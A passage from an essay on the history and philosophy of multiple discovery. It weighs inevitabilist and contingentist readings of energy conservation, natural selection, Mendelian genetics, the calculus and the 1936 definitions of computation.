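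Kuhn was aware of such differences, which is why he wrote of "pioneers" rather than discoverers. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* quotes his admission that the episode was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". He saw it as the rapid and disorderly emergence of the elements that others would soon assemble into the theory.

### Kuhn's explanation and its critics

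Kuhn wanted to know why so many of these elements appeared within about twenty years, and he gave three reasons.

Scientists had recently learned of many conversion processes, in which one natural power produces another. Batteries used chemical reactions to produce electricity. Ørsted showed in 1820 that a current moves a magnetic needle, and Faraday later used a moving magnet to produce a current. In one of Grove's demonstrations, light fell on a photographic plate in a box of water and set off a chemical reaction. The reaction produced a current, which moved a needle and heated a metal coil until it expanded.

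Kuhn's next factor was the concern with engines, which gave people a practical reason to measure work and what it took to produce it. *The Conservation of Energy* treats this concern and the interest in conversion as two aspects of a preoccupation with getting work out of nature as efficiently as possible. The remaining factor was *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy popular in German-speaking countries, whose followers saw all natural powers as forms of a single underlying power.

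Historians have since rejected much of this, and Katzir (2019) reviews their objections in *Employment Before Formulation*. P. M. Heimann showed that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, so these can't easily explain why the principle appeared in the 1840s. Engines mattered a great deal to Joule but not to Helmholtz, and Kragh finds that they played no part in Colding's early work.

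Of the influences Kuhn proposed, *Naturphilosophie* has held up worst. Caneva found no good evidence that it played a significant role in the ideas of Mayer or Colding. Belief in the unity of forces could plausibly have led someone to the conservation of energy, but he concluded that none of the important figures actually got there that way. Ørsted is also an awkward case for Kuhn, because he was a lifelong believer in *Naturphilosophie* but was unimpressed when a student brought him a theory of imperishable forces.

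Other critics doubted that there was a single discovery to explain. Yehuda Elkana argued that an English group worked on the efficiency of machines and concluded that heat is a kind of motion, while a mostly German group worked on animal heat and on philosophical questions about conservation. Crosbie Smith went further and considered the conservation of energy a cultural construction, part of a new "science of energy" that William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and his circle promoted in northern Britain.

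Katzir instead looked at how people used such ideas before anyone had stated the principle. From the late 1810s, scientists including Augustin Fresnel, André-Marie Ampère and Carnot solved particular problems by assuming that some quantity was conserved or that power cannot come from nothing. For example, Alessandro Volta thought that contact between two metals was enough to produce a battery's current. Peter Roget and later Faraday objected, without needing a definition of energy, that a battery does work and so must use something up, in this case its chemicals.

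Katzir argues that Faraday and Liebig successfully used an existing method, and that it is a mistake to say they half-discovered a law. They also knew of earlier arguments of the same kind, so they weren't fully independent.

*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, raises the number of pioneers from 12 to 20 and proposes different causes. It gives most weight to the spread of the view that heat is molecular motion, which allowed scientists to apply the established law of *vis viva* to heat. It also traces Mayer's and Helmholtz's interest in the energy of living things to Liebig's confused criticism of vital force. Nearly all of the 20 had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought.

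This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the case as twelve independent discoveries, but how serious depends on what each pioneer had read and when. The claim of independence would be damaged if a pioneer knew another's general principle before stating his own. Colding's citations of Mayer, Joule and Helmholtz in 1850 don't show that he relied on them in 1843, and reading Faraday on batteries is not the same as reading Mayer's conclusion.

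### One concept found many times, or one assembled later

The best evidence that this was a single discovery is that some of the people involved thought it was. In 1850 Joule wrote that Grove and Mayer had supported views similar to Faraday's. In a paper that the National Library of Scotland reproduces under *Lord Kelvin (1824-1907)*, Thomson credited Mayer with the first published statement of the principle that heat and work are convertible, although he thought Mayer had reached his figure for the conversion through a "false analogy" between a falling weight and a body being compressed. Colding spent years trying to establish his priority over Mayer, which would have been pointless if they had found different things.

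These judgements all came later, though, and some people had a stake in them. Colding could claim priority only if his imperishable forces were the same as Mayer's, yet he also insisted that his version was "more correct". Kuhn's rule for choosing pioneers has a similar weakness, because it relied partly on the opinion of immediate successors, who already knew the finished theory. They could pick out the parts of each earlier work that resembled it and easily ignore the parts that didn't, such as Colding's mental forces. Kragh says that only hindsight lets us see that even Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing.

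Scientific writing from the time supports the view that others assembled the principle afterwards. Kipnis examined about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer's and Joule's first publications. The mechanical equivalent of heat was by far the most common concept, while "energy conservation" was rare. Of 61 articles from 1851 to 1861, 42 mentioned Joule, 28 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, 23 Carnot, 20 Thomson and 11 Helmholtz. None mentioned Colding. Kuhn's list does not include Clausius or Thomson.

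These writers were citing Carnot's 1824 book on heat engines. In it he claimed that an engine produces work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, and that none of the heat is used up. This contradicts the conservation of energy. In 1850 Clausius allowed some of the heat to become work but kept most of Carnot's reasoning, which became an important part of the finished theory.

Several people seem to have found the fixed ratio between heat and work, using different methods and getting increasingly similar numbers. The general concept of energy seems more like something Clausius, Thomson and others put together from those findings, mechanics and Carnot's theory.

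### The three questions

The pioneers were all Europeans, and many of them knew the same mechanics and the same experiments with batteries. Most natural philosophers had also given up on perpetual motion by the end of the eighteenth century. Someone who believes that work can't come from nothing already accepts part of a conservation law, so P(M | S), the chance that shared conditions alone would produce a match, is high for the general idea. It is much lower for the numbers, because someone may infer from a belief in God or in the equality of cause and effect that a fixed rate exists, but can't infer that it is near 427 metres.

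The discoverers' results were more alike than their concepts. Mayer, Joule and Colding all measured or calculated the same ratio of work to heat, but there was less agreement about what was conserved. For Mayer it was causes, for Helmholtz the sum of what are now called kinetic and potential energy, and for Colding both physical and mental forces.

Caloric theory was a workable alternative for a time. It dealt with the same subject and conflicted with the new view, and Carnot used it to derive several laws of gases that held up. Friction was a problem for the theory, because if Joule could heat water merely by stirring it, heat could not be a fluid that is never created. Thomson, who then accepted caloric theory, recognised the difficulty when he heard Joule speak in 1847.

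Inevitabilists can also point to Helmholtz's derivation. Within his mechanics, anyone who rules out perpetual motion must accept that the sum of what we now call kinetic and potential energy is constant, even if they never calculate or name it. That fits Hacking's test, which requires only that another successful science implicitly contain our result. Thomson's circle made energy a central concept, but such a science might not. A physics that worked as well without giving energy a special place would be strong evidence for contingentism, but nobody has produced one.

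## Natural selection and Mendelian genetics

Natural selection is a clearer case of multiple discovery than the conservation of energy, because two people stated the same general idea and left good records of when they did. Charles Darwin thought of it in 1838 and wrote an outline in 1844, which his friend Joseph Hooker read. Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting animals in what is now Indonesia, thought of it in February 1858 and sent Darwin an essay. Hooker and the geologist Charles Lyell then had Wallace's essay and two extracts from Darwin's writings read to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858.

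### Two versions of one argument

Darwin and Wallace, in *Three Papers on the Tendency of Species to form Varieties*, went through much the same steps:

1. Animals and plants can multiply very fast. Darwin calculated that 16 birds could become 2,048 in seven years, even if only half the pairs raised young each year. Wallace calculated that one pair could become nearly ten million in fifteen years.
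2. Food and other limits keep the numbers of each species roughly constant, so most of the young must die.
3. Members of a species differ slightly, and some of the differences affect their chances of survival.
4. Those with a helpful difference live longer and leave more descendants, many of which inherit it.
5. Over enough generations the small changes add up, with no fixed limit, until there is a new species.

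Darwin imagined an island where rabbits slowly became scarce and hares more common. The foxes or dogs with the lightest bodies, longest limbs and best eyesight would be more likely to survive the season when food was scarce, and after a thousand generations the breed would be suited to catching hares. Wallace imagined a drought or a plague of locusts. The weakest variety of a species would die out first, then perhaps the parent species, and a superior variety would take over the territory.

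Darwin and Wallace disagreed about what domestic animals reveal about evolution. Darwin thought selection works in nature as it does in breeding. If Robert Bakewell could transform cattle in a few years by choosing which ones to breed from, he saw no reason to doubt what selection could do over a thousand generations. Wallace, in *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, treated breeding as an obstacle to the theory. Naturalists often argued that species must be fixed because domestic varieties tend to return to the ancestral form when left alone. Wallace answered that domestic animals are no guide to nature. Short-legged sheep and poodles exist only because people feed and protect them, so in the wild they would have to revert or die out. He later accepted Darwin's analogy, but he had reached the theory without it.

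Scholars dispute whether Darwin and Wallace disagreed about what competes. Darwin wrote about individuals, while Wallace usually wrote about varieties. The historian Peter Bowler argued in 1976 that Wallace meant subspecies by this, which would make his theory one of competition between groups. Beccaloni rejected this reading in *Was Alfred Russel Wallace a Group Selectionist?* (2022). He cited a notebook from 1855 and a letter from 1896, in which Wallace explained that his varieties had included individual variations.

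The letter is weak evidence, since Wallace wrote it 38 years after the essay, when biologists knew Darwin's version. The essay is better evidence, because in it Wallace wrote that each animal's existence depends on itself, and that an antelope with shorter or weaker legs would suffer more from big cats. But he also applied the same reasoning to competition between whole species. He probably had both individuals and groups in mind and saw no need to choose between them.

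Darwin's extracts also contained two ideas that Wallace's essay lacked. One was that males compete for females, which can produce features that do not help in finding food. The other was that land supports more life when very different kinds of organism share it, so descendants that differ from their relatives can live in places the others have not filled. Wallace also wrote of "continued divergence", but he meant only that new varieties would keep departing from the original type.

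### Beetles, Lyell and Malthus

Fifty years later Wallace (1909), in *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal*, asked why he and Darwin had succeeded where so many able people had failed. He answered that they had led similar lives. Both had been keen beetle collectors when young, and beetles come in a huge number of species that differ only slightly. Both then travelled in the tropics, where they saw how species vary from place to place and had plenty of time alone to think about it. Both had also read Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that human populations outgrow their food unless something checks them, and Wallace compared his effect on them to friction on a match.

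Lyell's *Principles of Geology* accustomed both Darwin and Wallace to slow changes over immense periods and to the idea of a struggle between species. They also came from a country where people often invoked Malthus in arguments about poverty.

Wallace attributed the discovery to conditions he and Darwin shared, but he listed those conditions after he knew that the two of them had agreed. Some other Victorians must have collected beetles, travelled and read Malthus without thinking of natural selection. Wallace also named three earlier writers who had stated the principle without applying it to the origin of species in general. They were William Wells, a physician, Patrick Matthew, who wrote about growing timber for ships, and Prichard. If they had the basic idea, it was possible to think of it without collecting beetles in the tropics, though using it to explain the whole variety of life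 seems to have required more.

### Biology without Darwin

In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), Bowler imagined that Darwin had died on the voyage of the *Beagle*. He thought biologists would still have accepted evolution in the late nineteenth century but explained it differently. Some would have believed that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire during life, and others that species follow trends built into their development. Many biologists did hold these views in the decades around 1900. In Bowler's scenario, natural selection becomes important only in the twentieth century, and the study of how embryos develop remains more central to biology.

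Bowler thought that Wallace, even if he had published, could not have taken Darwin's place, partly because his theory was different. That part of the argument is much weaker if Beccaloni is right about Wallace's varieties. The practical part is stronger. Charles Smith, who edits Wallace's writings online, notes that Wallace had not intended the essay for publication in the form in which he sent it. Wallace was far from London, and Darwin's friends put the essay before the Linnean Society. He also lacked the evidence that Darwin had spent twenty years collecting. In his speech, Wallace suggested dividing the credit in proportion to the time each had spent on the theory before it became public, which he gave as twenty years for Darwin and one week for himself.

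An inevitabilist can also point out that biologists in Bowler's scenario still discover natural selection, only some decades later, and argue that Darwin's death would therefore have changed little besides the date. But the scenario suggests that the order of discovery matters too. Biologists who already had a working account of evolution might have added natural selection to it as one more factor, whereas actual biologists made it central. This is hard to test in Darwin's case, but something similar happened in the study of heredity, where two accounts did compete and one lost.

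### Three yellow peas to one green

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, published his experiments on peas in 1866. In one of them he crossed plants that always had yellow seeds with plants that always had green ones. All the seeds of the next generation were yellow. He grew plants from these seeds and let them fertilise themselves, and green seeds reappeared among their offspring. He counted 6,022 yellow and 2,001 green, a ratio of 3.01 to 1.

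The modern explanation is that each plant has two copies of a factor for seed colour, which can be A (yellow) or a (green). The original parents were AA and aa. Each gave one copy to its offspring, which were therefore all Aa. They were yellow because A is dominant, meaning that one copy is enough to produce its colour. When an Aa plant fertilises itself, half of its pollen carries A and half carries a, and the same is true of its egg cells. The four combinations are equally likely:

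| | Pollen with A | Pollen with a |
|---|---|---|
| **Egg with A** | AA, yellow | Aa, yellow |
| **Egg with a** | Aa, yellow | aa, green |

Each combination has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, so three quarters of the seeds should be yellow. A third of the yellow seeds should be AA and have only yellow descendants. The other two thirds look the same but should be Aa and produce both colours. Mendel grew 519 plants from yellow seeds, and 166 had only yellow seeds while 353 had both colours, a ratio close to 1 to 2.

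Mendel himself put this somewhat differently. His letters stood for visible characters, as *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* points out, and he never formulated the "Mendelian laws" that textbooks credit to him. Those were formulated in 1900, when the botanists Hugo de Vries (Dutch), Carl Correns (German) and Erich von Tschermak (Austrian) reported similar results.

### How independent the rediscovery was

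All three said they had read Mendel only after doing their own experiments and drawing their own conclusions. There are reasons to doubt this account.

De Vries published first. *Johann Gregor Mendel* reports that he mentioned Mendel in a footnote and questions how honest he was about Mendel's influence on him, while *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* says he at first failed to credit Mendel. The two accounts are compatible, because de Vries published more than one paper that spring and the short French one left Mendel out.

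Correns was more generous. After reading de Vries, he wrote that Mendel had obtained the same results in the 1860s and given "exactly the same explanation". But he seems to have come across Mendel's paper as early as 1896. He had also studied under Carl Nägeli, the botanist to whom Mendel had described his work in a series of letters. According to *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, Correns knew from conversations with Nägeli that Nägeli and Mendel had collaborated closely, and he later published ten of Mendel's letters. Tschermak has the weakest claim. Some historians doubt that he understood the explanation for the ratio when he first published.

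Counting Mendel's theory as four independent discoveries would therefore be too generous. De Vries and Correns did their own crosses, and there is little reason to doubt their counts. But someone who has a 3 to 1 ratio and Mendel's paper does not need to work out the explanation alone. The rediscovery is much better evidence that scientists found the ratio independently than that they independently arrived at the concept of paired factors.

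Like Perkin's recipe for mauve, the ratio itself doesn't seem to depend on who discovers it. Anyone who crosses the right peas and counts enough seeds should get about 3 to 1, provided they sort the seeds into yellow and green.

### Weldon's objection

The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon thought this sorting was the mistake. In 1902 he published a photograph of peas from several commercial varieties, which showed every shade between yellow and green. Jamieson and Radick (2017) explain in *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum* that his larger objection was to how Mendel's supporters treated dominance as a permanent property of a character, as if yellow were always dominant over green. Weldon knew from recent experiments on embryos that the same part of an organism can develop differently in different surroundings. He concluded that a character may be dominant in one setting and not in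 another, depending on the rest of the plant's inheritance and on its environment.

Weldon saw some value in Mendel's patterns, but he thought they showed how inheritance works under highly unusual conditions and were little guide to natural populations. Mendel had bred his stocks until they were pure, which removed most of the variation that would have interfered. Weldon was also the first to notice that Mendel's numbers fit the theory a little too well.

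William Bateson was Mendel's main champion in England. He and Weldon had been friends but had already fallen out. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* describes an angry exchange in the journal *Nature* over whether modern garden flowers had arisen gradually. Their dispute over Mendel ended when Weldon died in 1906, aged 46, leaving his book *Theory of Inheritance* unfinished.

The historian Gregory Radick argues in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023) that Weldon could have won. Weldon's side was starting to gain the upper hand, according to *Greg Radick*, an interview on the Genetics Unzipped podcast. In the genetics that Radick imagines, the main subject is the interaction between genes and their surroundings, and Mendel's peas are a special case in which researchers can ignore that interaction.

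His best evidence is that Mendel's followers accepted Weldon's main point. In 1915 T. H. Morgan and his students, whose work on fruit flies founded modern genetics, wrote that every character results from hereditary factors reacting with each other and with the environment, but they said little more about it. Other biologists returned to the point for decades without making it central to genetics. In 1977 Peter Medawar gave the example of phenylketonuria, a condition in which children can't break down phenylalanine, a common component of protein. The genes follow Mendel's rules, but a child who grows up without phenylalanine in the diet avoids the mental disability, so it is as reasonable to call the disability environmental as genetic. Medawar also described a shrimp whose eye colour follows Mendel's rules at some temperatures but, with some combinations of genes, seems to depend entirely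 on the environment.

The main problem for Radick's argument is that Mendelism was productive because it left so much out. Morgan's group worked out the order of genes along a chromosome from how often clear-cut traits were inherited together, which would have been much harder with traits that shade into each other. Weldon's successors could have used pure stocks for the same purpose, since he accepted that such stocks were informative within limits. But his successors would have had less reason to start there, and it is hard to know how much time they would have lost. Weldon's theory was also unfinished, so it is open to Steven French's objection that nobody can say whether a sketch of a theory would have succeeded.

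### The Leeds experiment

Radick went further than most contingentists towards meeting the demand for a rival science. He worked with Annie Jamieson, a historian trained in biology, and the education researcher Jenny Lewis to design the introductory course that universities might now teach if Weldon had prevailed. According to the University of Leeds' *Peas in a pod?*, they wanted to see whether the course would change students' belief in genetic determinism, the view that genes determine what people are like almost regardless of environment.

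Jamieson taught the course in the autumn of 2013. The first lecture compared honey bees with mice. In the bees, the same genome produces a queen or a worker depending on how the larva is raised, while the mice become fat or stay thin on identical food because of a difference in one gene. She then showed students the many causes of heart disease and asked them what the "gene for" it might be. She spoke throughout of genes "involved in" a trait and never mentioned Mendel or his peas. The comparison group took the university's ordinary genetics module, which began with Mendel.

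Both groups answered the same questionnaire before and after. A lower score means less belief in genetic determinism.

| | Ordinary course | Weldonian course |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 28, first-year biology | 28, second-year humanities |
| Teaching | 33 lectures, 3 problem classes | 9 lectures |
| Determinism score before | −4.46 | −3.87 |
| Determinism score after | −4.29 | −6.75 |
| Agreed that selection under slavery explains Jamaican sprinters' success, before | 17% | 54% |
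| The same, after | 24% | 36% |

The fall in the Weldonian group's score was statistically significant, and the small rise in the other group's was not. Both groups gained about one mark out of 16 on a test of basic genetics. All the Weldonian students passed a final exam that reused some questions from the ordinary module, so starting with the complications didn't prevent them from learning the subject.

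Jamieson and Radick called the study exploratory and acknowledged its faults. The university would not let them experiment on biology students' degrees, so the groups came from different subjects and years. The groups also had different teachers, and students were not randomly assigned to courses. The questionnaire's items were not very consistent with one another (the reliability of the determinism section was 0.47, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), and nobody followed up systematically to see whether the effect lasted. A significant fall in one group and no significant change in the other is also weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. Jamieson wrote and gave the lectures, so some students may simply have learned which answers she would prefer.

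Even a flawless version would have tested only part of Radick's claim. It could have shown that a Weldonian genetics can be taught and leaves people with different beliefs, but not that Weldon's followers would have made as many discoveries as Mendel's.

### The same molecules by another route

An inevitabilist can reply that biologists would have found chromosomes, DNA and the genetic code no matter who won, because the chemistry of inheritance doesn't depend on which examples come first in the textbook. The Leeds course did cover the structure of DNA, how cells copy and read it, and how to map genes on chromosomes. But Jamieson took all of that from existing genetics, so the course can't show that a Weldonian science would have discovered it.

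Biologists probably would have discovered DNA's role in heredity and its structure without the ratios Mendel found in peas, since little of that work depended on them. The experiments that identified DNA as the hereditary material used bacteria, and researchers worked out its structure from chemistry and X-ray images.

The concepts might still have been different. Geneticists would describe dominance as a relation between two versions of a gene in a particular setting, and would not speak of "a gene for" a trait. They would treat traits that follow Mendel's ratios as unusual cases that need explaining, whereas our textbooks start with such traits and introduce the rest as complications. Phenylketonuria might be a standard example of how diet matters. There might also have been more early research on development and less on single genes. All this is compatible with the same DNA sequences and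 biochemistry.

### The three questions

Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus and Lyell, collected specimens, travelled and grown up in British culture. P(M | S) is therefore fairly high, though somewhat reduced because earlier writers had part of the idea without having made such travels. It is low for Mendel's 3 to 1 ratio, because shared schooling doesn't affect the proportions in which seed types appear. It is much higher for his explanation of the ratio, because the rediscoverers could read it.

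Darwin and Wallace agreed more deeply about natural selection than Mayer and Helmholtz did about energy. They proposed the same mechanism to explain the same things, and differed mainly in how they reached the idea and what they added to it. Mendel and his rediscoverers had very similar numerical results, but later readers contributed much to the textbook concept of paired hereditary factors.

Natural selection had widely supported rivals around 1900, but none of them remained as successful. Weldon's approach is a better candidate for a workable alternative, though it only partly meets Trizio's conditions. It dealt with the same subject as Mendelism and might have been as successful. It conflicted with early Mendelism over whether dominance is permanent, but later geneticists came to agree with Weldon on that point, so the remaining disagreement is over which cases are central. An inevitabilist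 about facts can accept this, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks the world also determines the concepts, because the same facts about genes seem to allow at least two ways of organising them.

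## The calculus and the definition of computation

Mathematicians can sometimes prove whether two people discovered the same thing, whereas historians have no such way to settle the question for Mayer and Helmholtz. Proofs have settled it for the two versions of the calculus that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed in the seventeenth century, and for several definitions of computation from the 1930s. When we are certain that the results agree, it is easier to see how far the concepts agree.

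### One slope by two methods

The calculus is the mathematics of rates of change and areas. One of its basic problems is to find how steep a curve is at a given point. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, but the slope of the curve y = x² increases with x. Newton found a general method in England in 1665 and 1666, and Leibniz, a German philosopher and diplomat, found one in Paris in 1675.

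Newton thought of x and y as quantities that flow in time, like the distances a moving point covers. He called their speeds fluxions and later wrote them as ẋ and ẏ. In a very short time o, x grows by ẋo and y by ẏo. Leibniz thought of a curve without reference to time, as a series of points infinitely close together, and wrote dx and dy for the differences between neighbouring values of x and y.

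| Step | Newton | Leibniz |
|---|---|---|
| Put the new values into y = x² | y + ẏo = (x + ẋo)² | y + dy = (x + dx)² |
| Multiply out and subtract y = x² | ẏo = 2xẋo + ẋ²o² | dy = 2x dx + dx² |
| Divide by the change in x | ẏ/ẋ = 2x + ẋo | dy/dx = 2x + dx |
| Drop the last term | ẏ/ẋ = 2x | dy/dx = 2x |

Newton and Leibniz both find that the slope is 2x, so at x = 3 it is 6. Anyone can turn Newton's working into Leibniz's by replacing ẋo with dx and ẏo with dy. Karl Marx, who studied the calculus late in life, made the same comparison in his *Mathematical Manuscripts*. He differentiated the product of two changing quantities by Newton's method and then by Leibniz's, and the two calculations correspond line by line.

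Newton's and Leibniz's concepts are less alike. Newton came to insist that lines are generated by a moving point and do not consist of tiny parts. Leibniz's calculus is closer to algebra. *A New Method for Finding Maxima and Minima*, where he first published it in 1684, gives rules for working with differences. For example, the difference of a constant is zero, and the difference of a sum is the sum of the differences. People could follow these rules without picturing motion or anything else.

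The derivative that students now learn is a third concept. It treats y as a function of x and assigns a slope to each value of x. The contrast becomes visible when someone takes differences twice. From dy = 2x dx, Leibniz's rules give

ddy = 2 dx² + 2x ddx

The last term depends on how the successive values of x are spaced. If they are evenly spaced, ddx is zero and ddy is 2 dx². If the values of y are evenly spaced instead, ddy is zero. *Differentials, Higher-Order Differentials and the Derivative in the Leibnizian Calculus* examines this dependence and how mathematicians later eliminated it. Newton had the same freedom, because he could choose which quantity flows at a steady speed. In this respect, the two original concepts resemble each other more than they resemble the modern one.

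### What Newton and Leibniz had read

Both men inherited most of the ingredients. René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat had described curves with equations. Fermat had also found tangents by changing x slightly and later dropping the terms that contained the change, much as in the table. John Wallis, Isaac Barrow and James Gregory were working on such problems in this period, and *The origins of the infinitesimal calculus* (1987) covers the geometric methods of the time. Barrow and Gregory knew that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse problems, although they expressed this in geometry.

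Newton learned mainly from Descartes and Wallis. He also relied heavily on infinite series, some of which mathematicians in Kerala had found long before. Leibniz was guided in Paris by the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens and took an important idea about tiny triangles on a curve from Blaise Pascal. Newton and Leibniz added a general procedure, where their predecessors had mostly used separate tricks for separate curves.

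They also had some contact. In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters through the secretary of the Royal Society. He explained his work on series but hid the method of fluxions in an anagram, which nobody could have decoded without already knowing the answer. Leibniz visited London that October, saw one of Newton's unpublished papers, and copied parts about series. By then he had been using dx in his private notes for almost a year. He described his method openly to Newton in 1677.

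Newton's supporters later accused Leibniz of plagiarism, and in 1712 a Royal Society committee decided for Newton, who was the society's president and wrote much of the committee's report. Historians now agree that the two men found their methods independently. But they were independent only in a narrow sense, because they had read many of the same authors and were trying to solve the same problems.

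### Limits, and infinitesimals again

Neither man could fully justify the last step in the table. The philosopher George Berkeley complained in 1734 that o can't be zero when one divides by it, but has to be zero when one drops the term that contains it.

In the nineteenth century Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass replaced both motion and infinitely small differences with limits. If h is an ordinary non-zero change in x, the slope of the line between the two points on the curve is exactly 2x + h. For any positive margin of error ε, however small, the slope is within ε of 2x whenever the size of h is less than ε. This is all it means for the limit to be 2x, and it doesn't require dividing by zero or using infinitely small numbers.

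Infinitesimals seemed to have failed as a serious foundation for calculus until the logician Abraham Robinson made them rigorous in the 1960s. He extended the number system to include numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Every finite number in the larger system is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, called its standard part. For y = x², if dx is infinitesimal, dy/dx equals 2x + dx, and the slope is its standard part, 2x. This answers Berkeley's objection, because dx is never zero and is only rounded off at the end.

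According to *Marx versus Engels on infinitesimals* (2026), Robinson built on work by Edwin Hewitt (1948) and Jerzy Łoś (1955), and Karel Hrbacek and Edward Nelson later developed versions in which the infinitesimals lie within the ordinary number line. Nelson's version comes with a proof that mathematicians can reach the same results about ordinary mathematics with or without infinitesimals.

Scholars disagree about whether Robinson revived Leibniz's concept or invented a new one. *Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) reports that many historians deny any real continuity between the two, because Leibniz did not anticipate the modern logic on which Robinson's theory depends. Robinson saw Leibniz as a kindred spirit, partly because Leibniz had called infinitesimals fictions. The paper agrees with Robinson and argues that Leibniz's defence of his method led towards an analysis that is rigorous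 by today's standards.

The procedure seems to have survived better than the justification. Someone who learned to calculate from Leibniz could follow Robinson's calculation of a slope, but not his reasons for trusting it. Those reasons come from set theory and logic, which developed when mathematicians already used limits, so it is hard to say whether infinitesimals could have become rigorous first. But once both foundations existed, the results gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

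### The question that Church, Turing and Post faced

People had used step-by-step methods for thousands of years without needing to define them. The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, made a definition necessary. The problem is to find a method that can determine whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928, and they expected someone to find such a method.

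Producing a method is enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of a method, because the proof must rule out every possible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal idea of an "effective" method, which consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person using only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

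In 1936 three logicians published exact versions of this idea:

- Alonzo Church, at Princeton, gave two. One used recursive functions, which people calculate from equations such as a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. These two are enough to work out any sum. The other was the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function and calculation is repeated substitution. The number 2, for instance, is the instruction to apply some other function twice.
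- Alan Turing, at Cambridge, described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. A finite table tells it what to do next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the machine moves right until it reaches a blank square, prints a stroke and stops.
- Emil Post, in New York, imagined a worker moving along an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether a box has a mark, all according to a numbered list of directions.

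Post knew of Church's work but not of Turing's, although his worker is almost the same as Turing's machine. He was trying to define what it means to solve a general problem, while Church and Turing went on to answer Hilbert's question. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore also determine whether any machine prints the symbol, so no such machine can exist. Church had published the same negative answer a few months earlier, and Hilbert and Ackermann removed their hopeful prediction from the next edition of their book.

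### What the equivalence proofs establish

Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the recursive functions of positive integers are exactly those that the lambda calculus can define. Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper for publication, and he quickly proved that his machines compute the same functions. Such proofs give a procedure for translating any definition in the lambda calculus into a table for a machine, and another for translating back.

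The proofs establish that the definitions pick out the same class of functions, but not that this class includes everything a person could work out by rote. That claim is the Church–Turing thesis, and a proof of equivalence can't settle it because the thesis connects an exact notion to an informal one. Post criticised Church for presenting the thesis as a definition, which he thought "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

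The logician Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error, in which every definition is wrong in the same way. A similar error nearly occurred in the 1920s, when logicians could still hope that the primitive recursive functions, a class with a simple and natural definition, were all the functions that people can calculate by rote. Ackermann then described a function that people can calculate but that is not in the class.

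Turing answered this kind of worry by analysing what a human clerk does. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can see only a limited number of squares at once, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Each elementary step changes at most one symbol. Turing argued that a machine can imitate anyone who works within these limits. In case anyone doubted that a machine could match human states of mind, he added that the clerk could instead write a note at each step with instructions for the next.

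This argument persuaded people whom Church's definitions had not. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal to use the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory", but he accepted Turing's analysis as correct beyond doubt. Church also granted that Turing's version made the connection with the ordinary idea of computation more evident. Two definitions can thus cover the same functions and still differ as concepts, in that only one explains why this is the right class of functions.

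In 1946 Gödel said computability was remarkable because it was the first interesting notion about knowledge to be given an absolute definition, "one not depending on the formalism chosen". Giving a Turing machine more tapes, or replacing it with the lambda calculus, does not change which functions are computable. Provability does depend on the formalism, because stronger axioms allow more theorems.

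### How much the agreement owes to a small community

The people who defined computation in 1936 were working on the same problem or closely related ones, and they had read many of the same papers. Gödel had lectured on recursive functions at Princeton in 1934, where Church and his students were working. They all wanted to formalize rote calculation by a person with pencil and paper.

These shared conditions can explain why they looked for a definition, and perhaps why they did so at about the same time, but not why the definitions are equivalent. If the lambda calculus had computed fewer functions than Turing's machines, a shared education could not have produced a valid proof that they computed the same ones. In this respect the case is much stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of measurements.

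Later definitions add to the evidence of convergence. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov defined algorithms as rules for rewriting strings of letters, and John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis used machines that add to and subtract from numbers in a set of registers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that every attempt at an exact definition has turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. But the inventors of these later definitions already knew which class of functions they should get. Someone whose system computed less would probably have called it a restricted system, and nobody would count it as a failed match.

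Systems designed for other purposes avoid this problem. Moses Schönfinkel introduced combinators in 1924 to remove variables from logic. They are simple operations such as K, which takes two inputs and discards the second. Combinators can express every computable function, even though he published twelve years before Turing. He also belonged to Hilbert's circle, so he was hardly an outsider, but he could not have been aiming at a definition that did not yet exist.

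The choice of what to define might also have been different. Turing's machines have unlimited time and paper. A community more interested in practical calculation might have focused on what people can compute in a reasonable time and treated Turing's class as a curiosity. Computer scientists took up that narrower question in the 1960s, and two of them independently reached the same important answer.

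### NP-completeness in Toronto and Moscow

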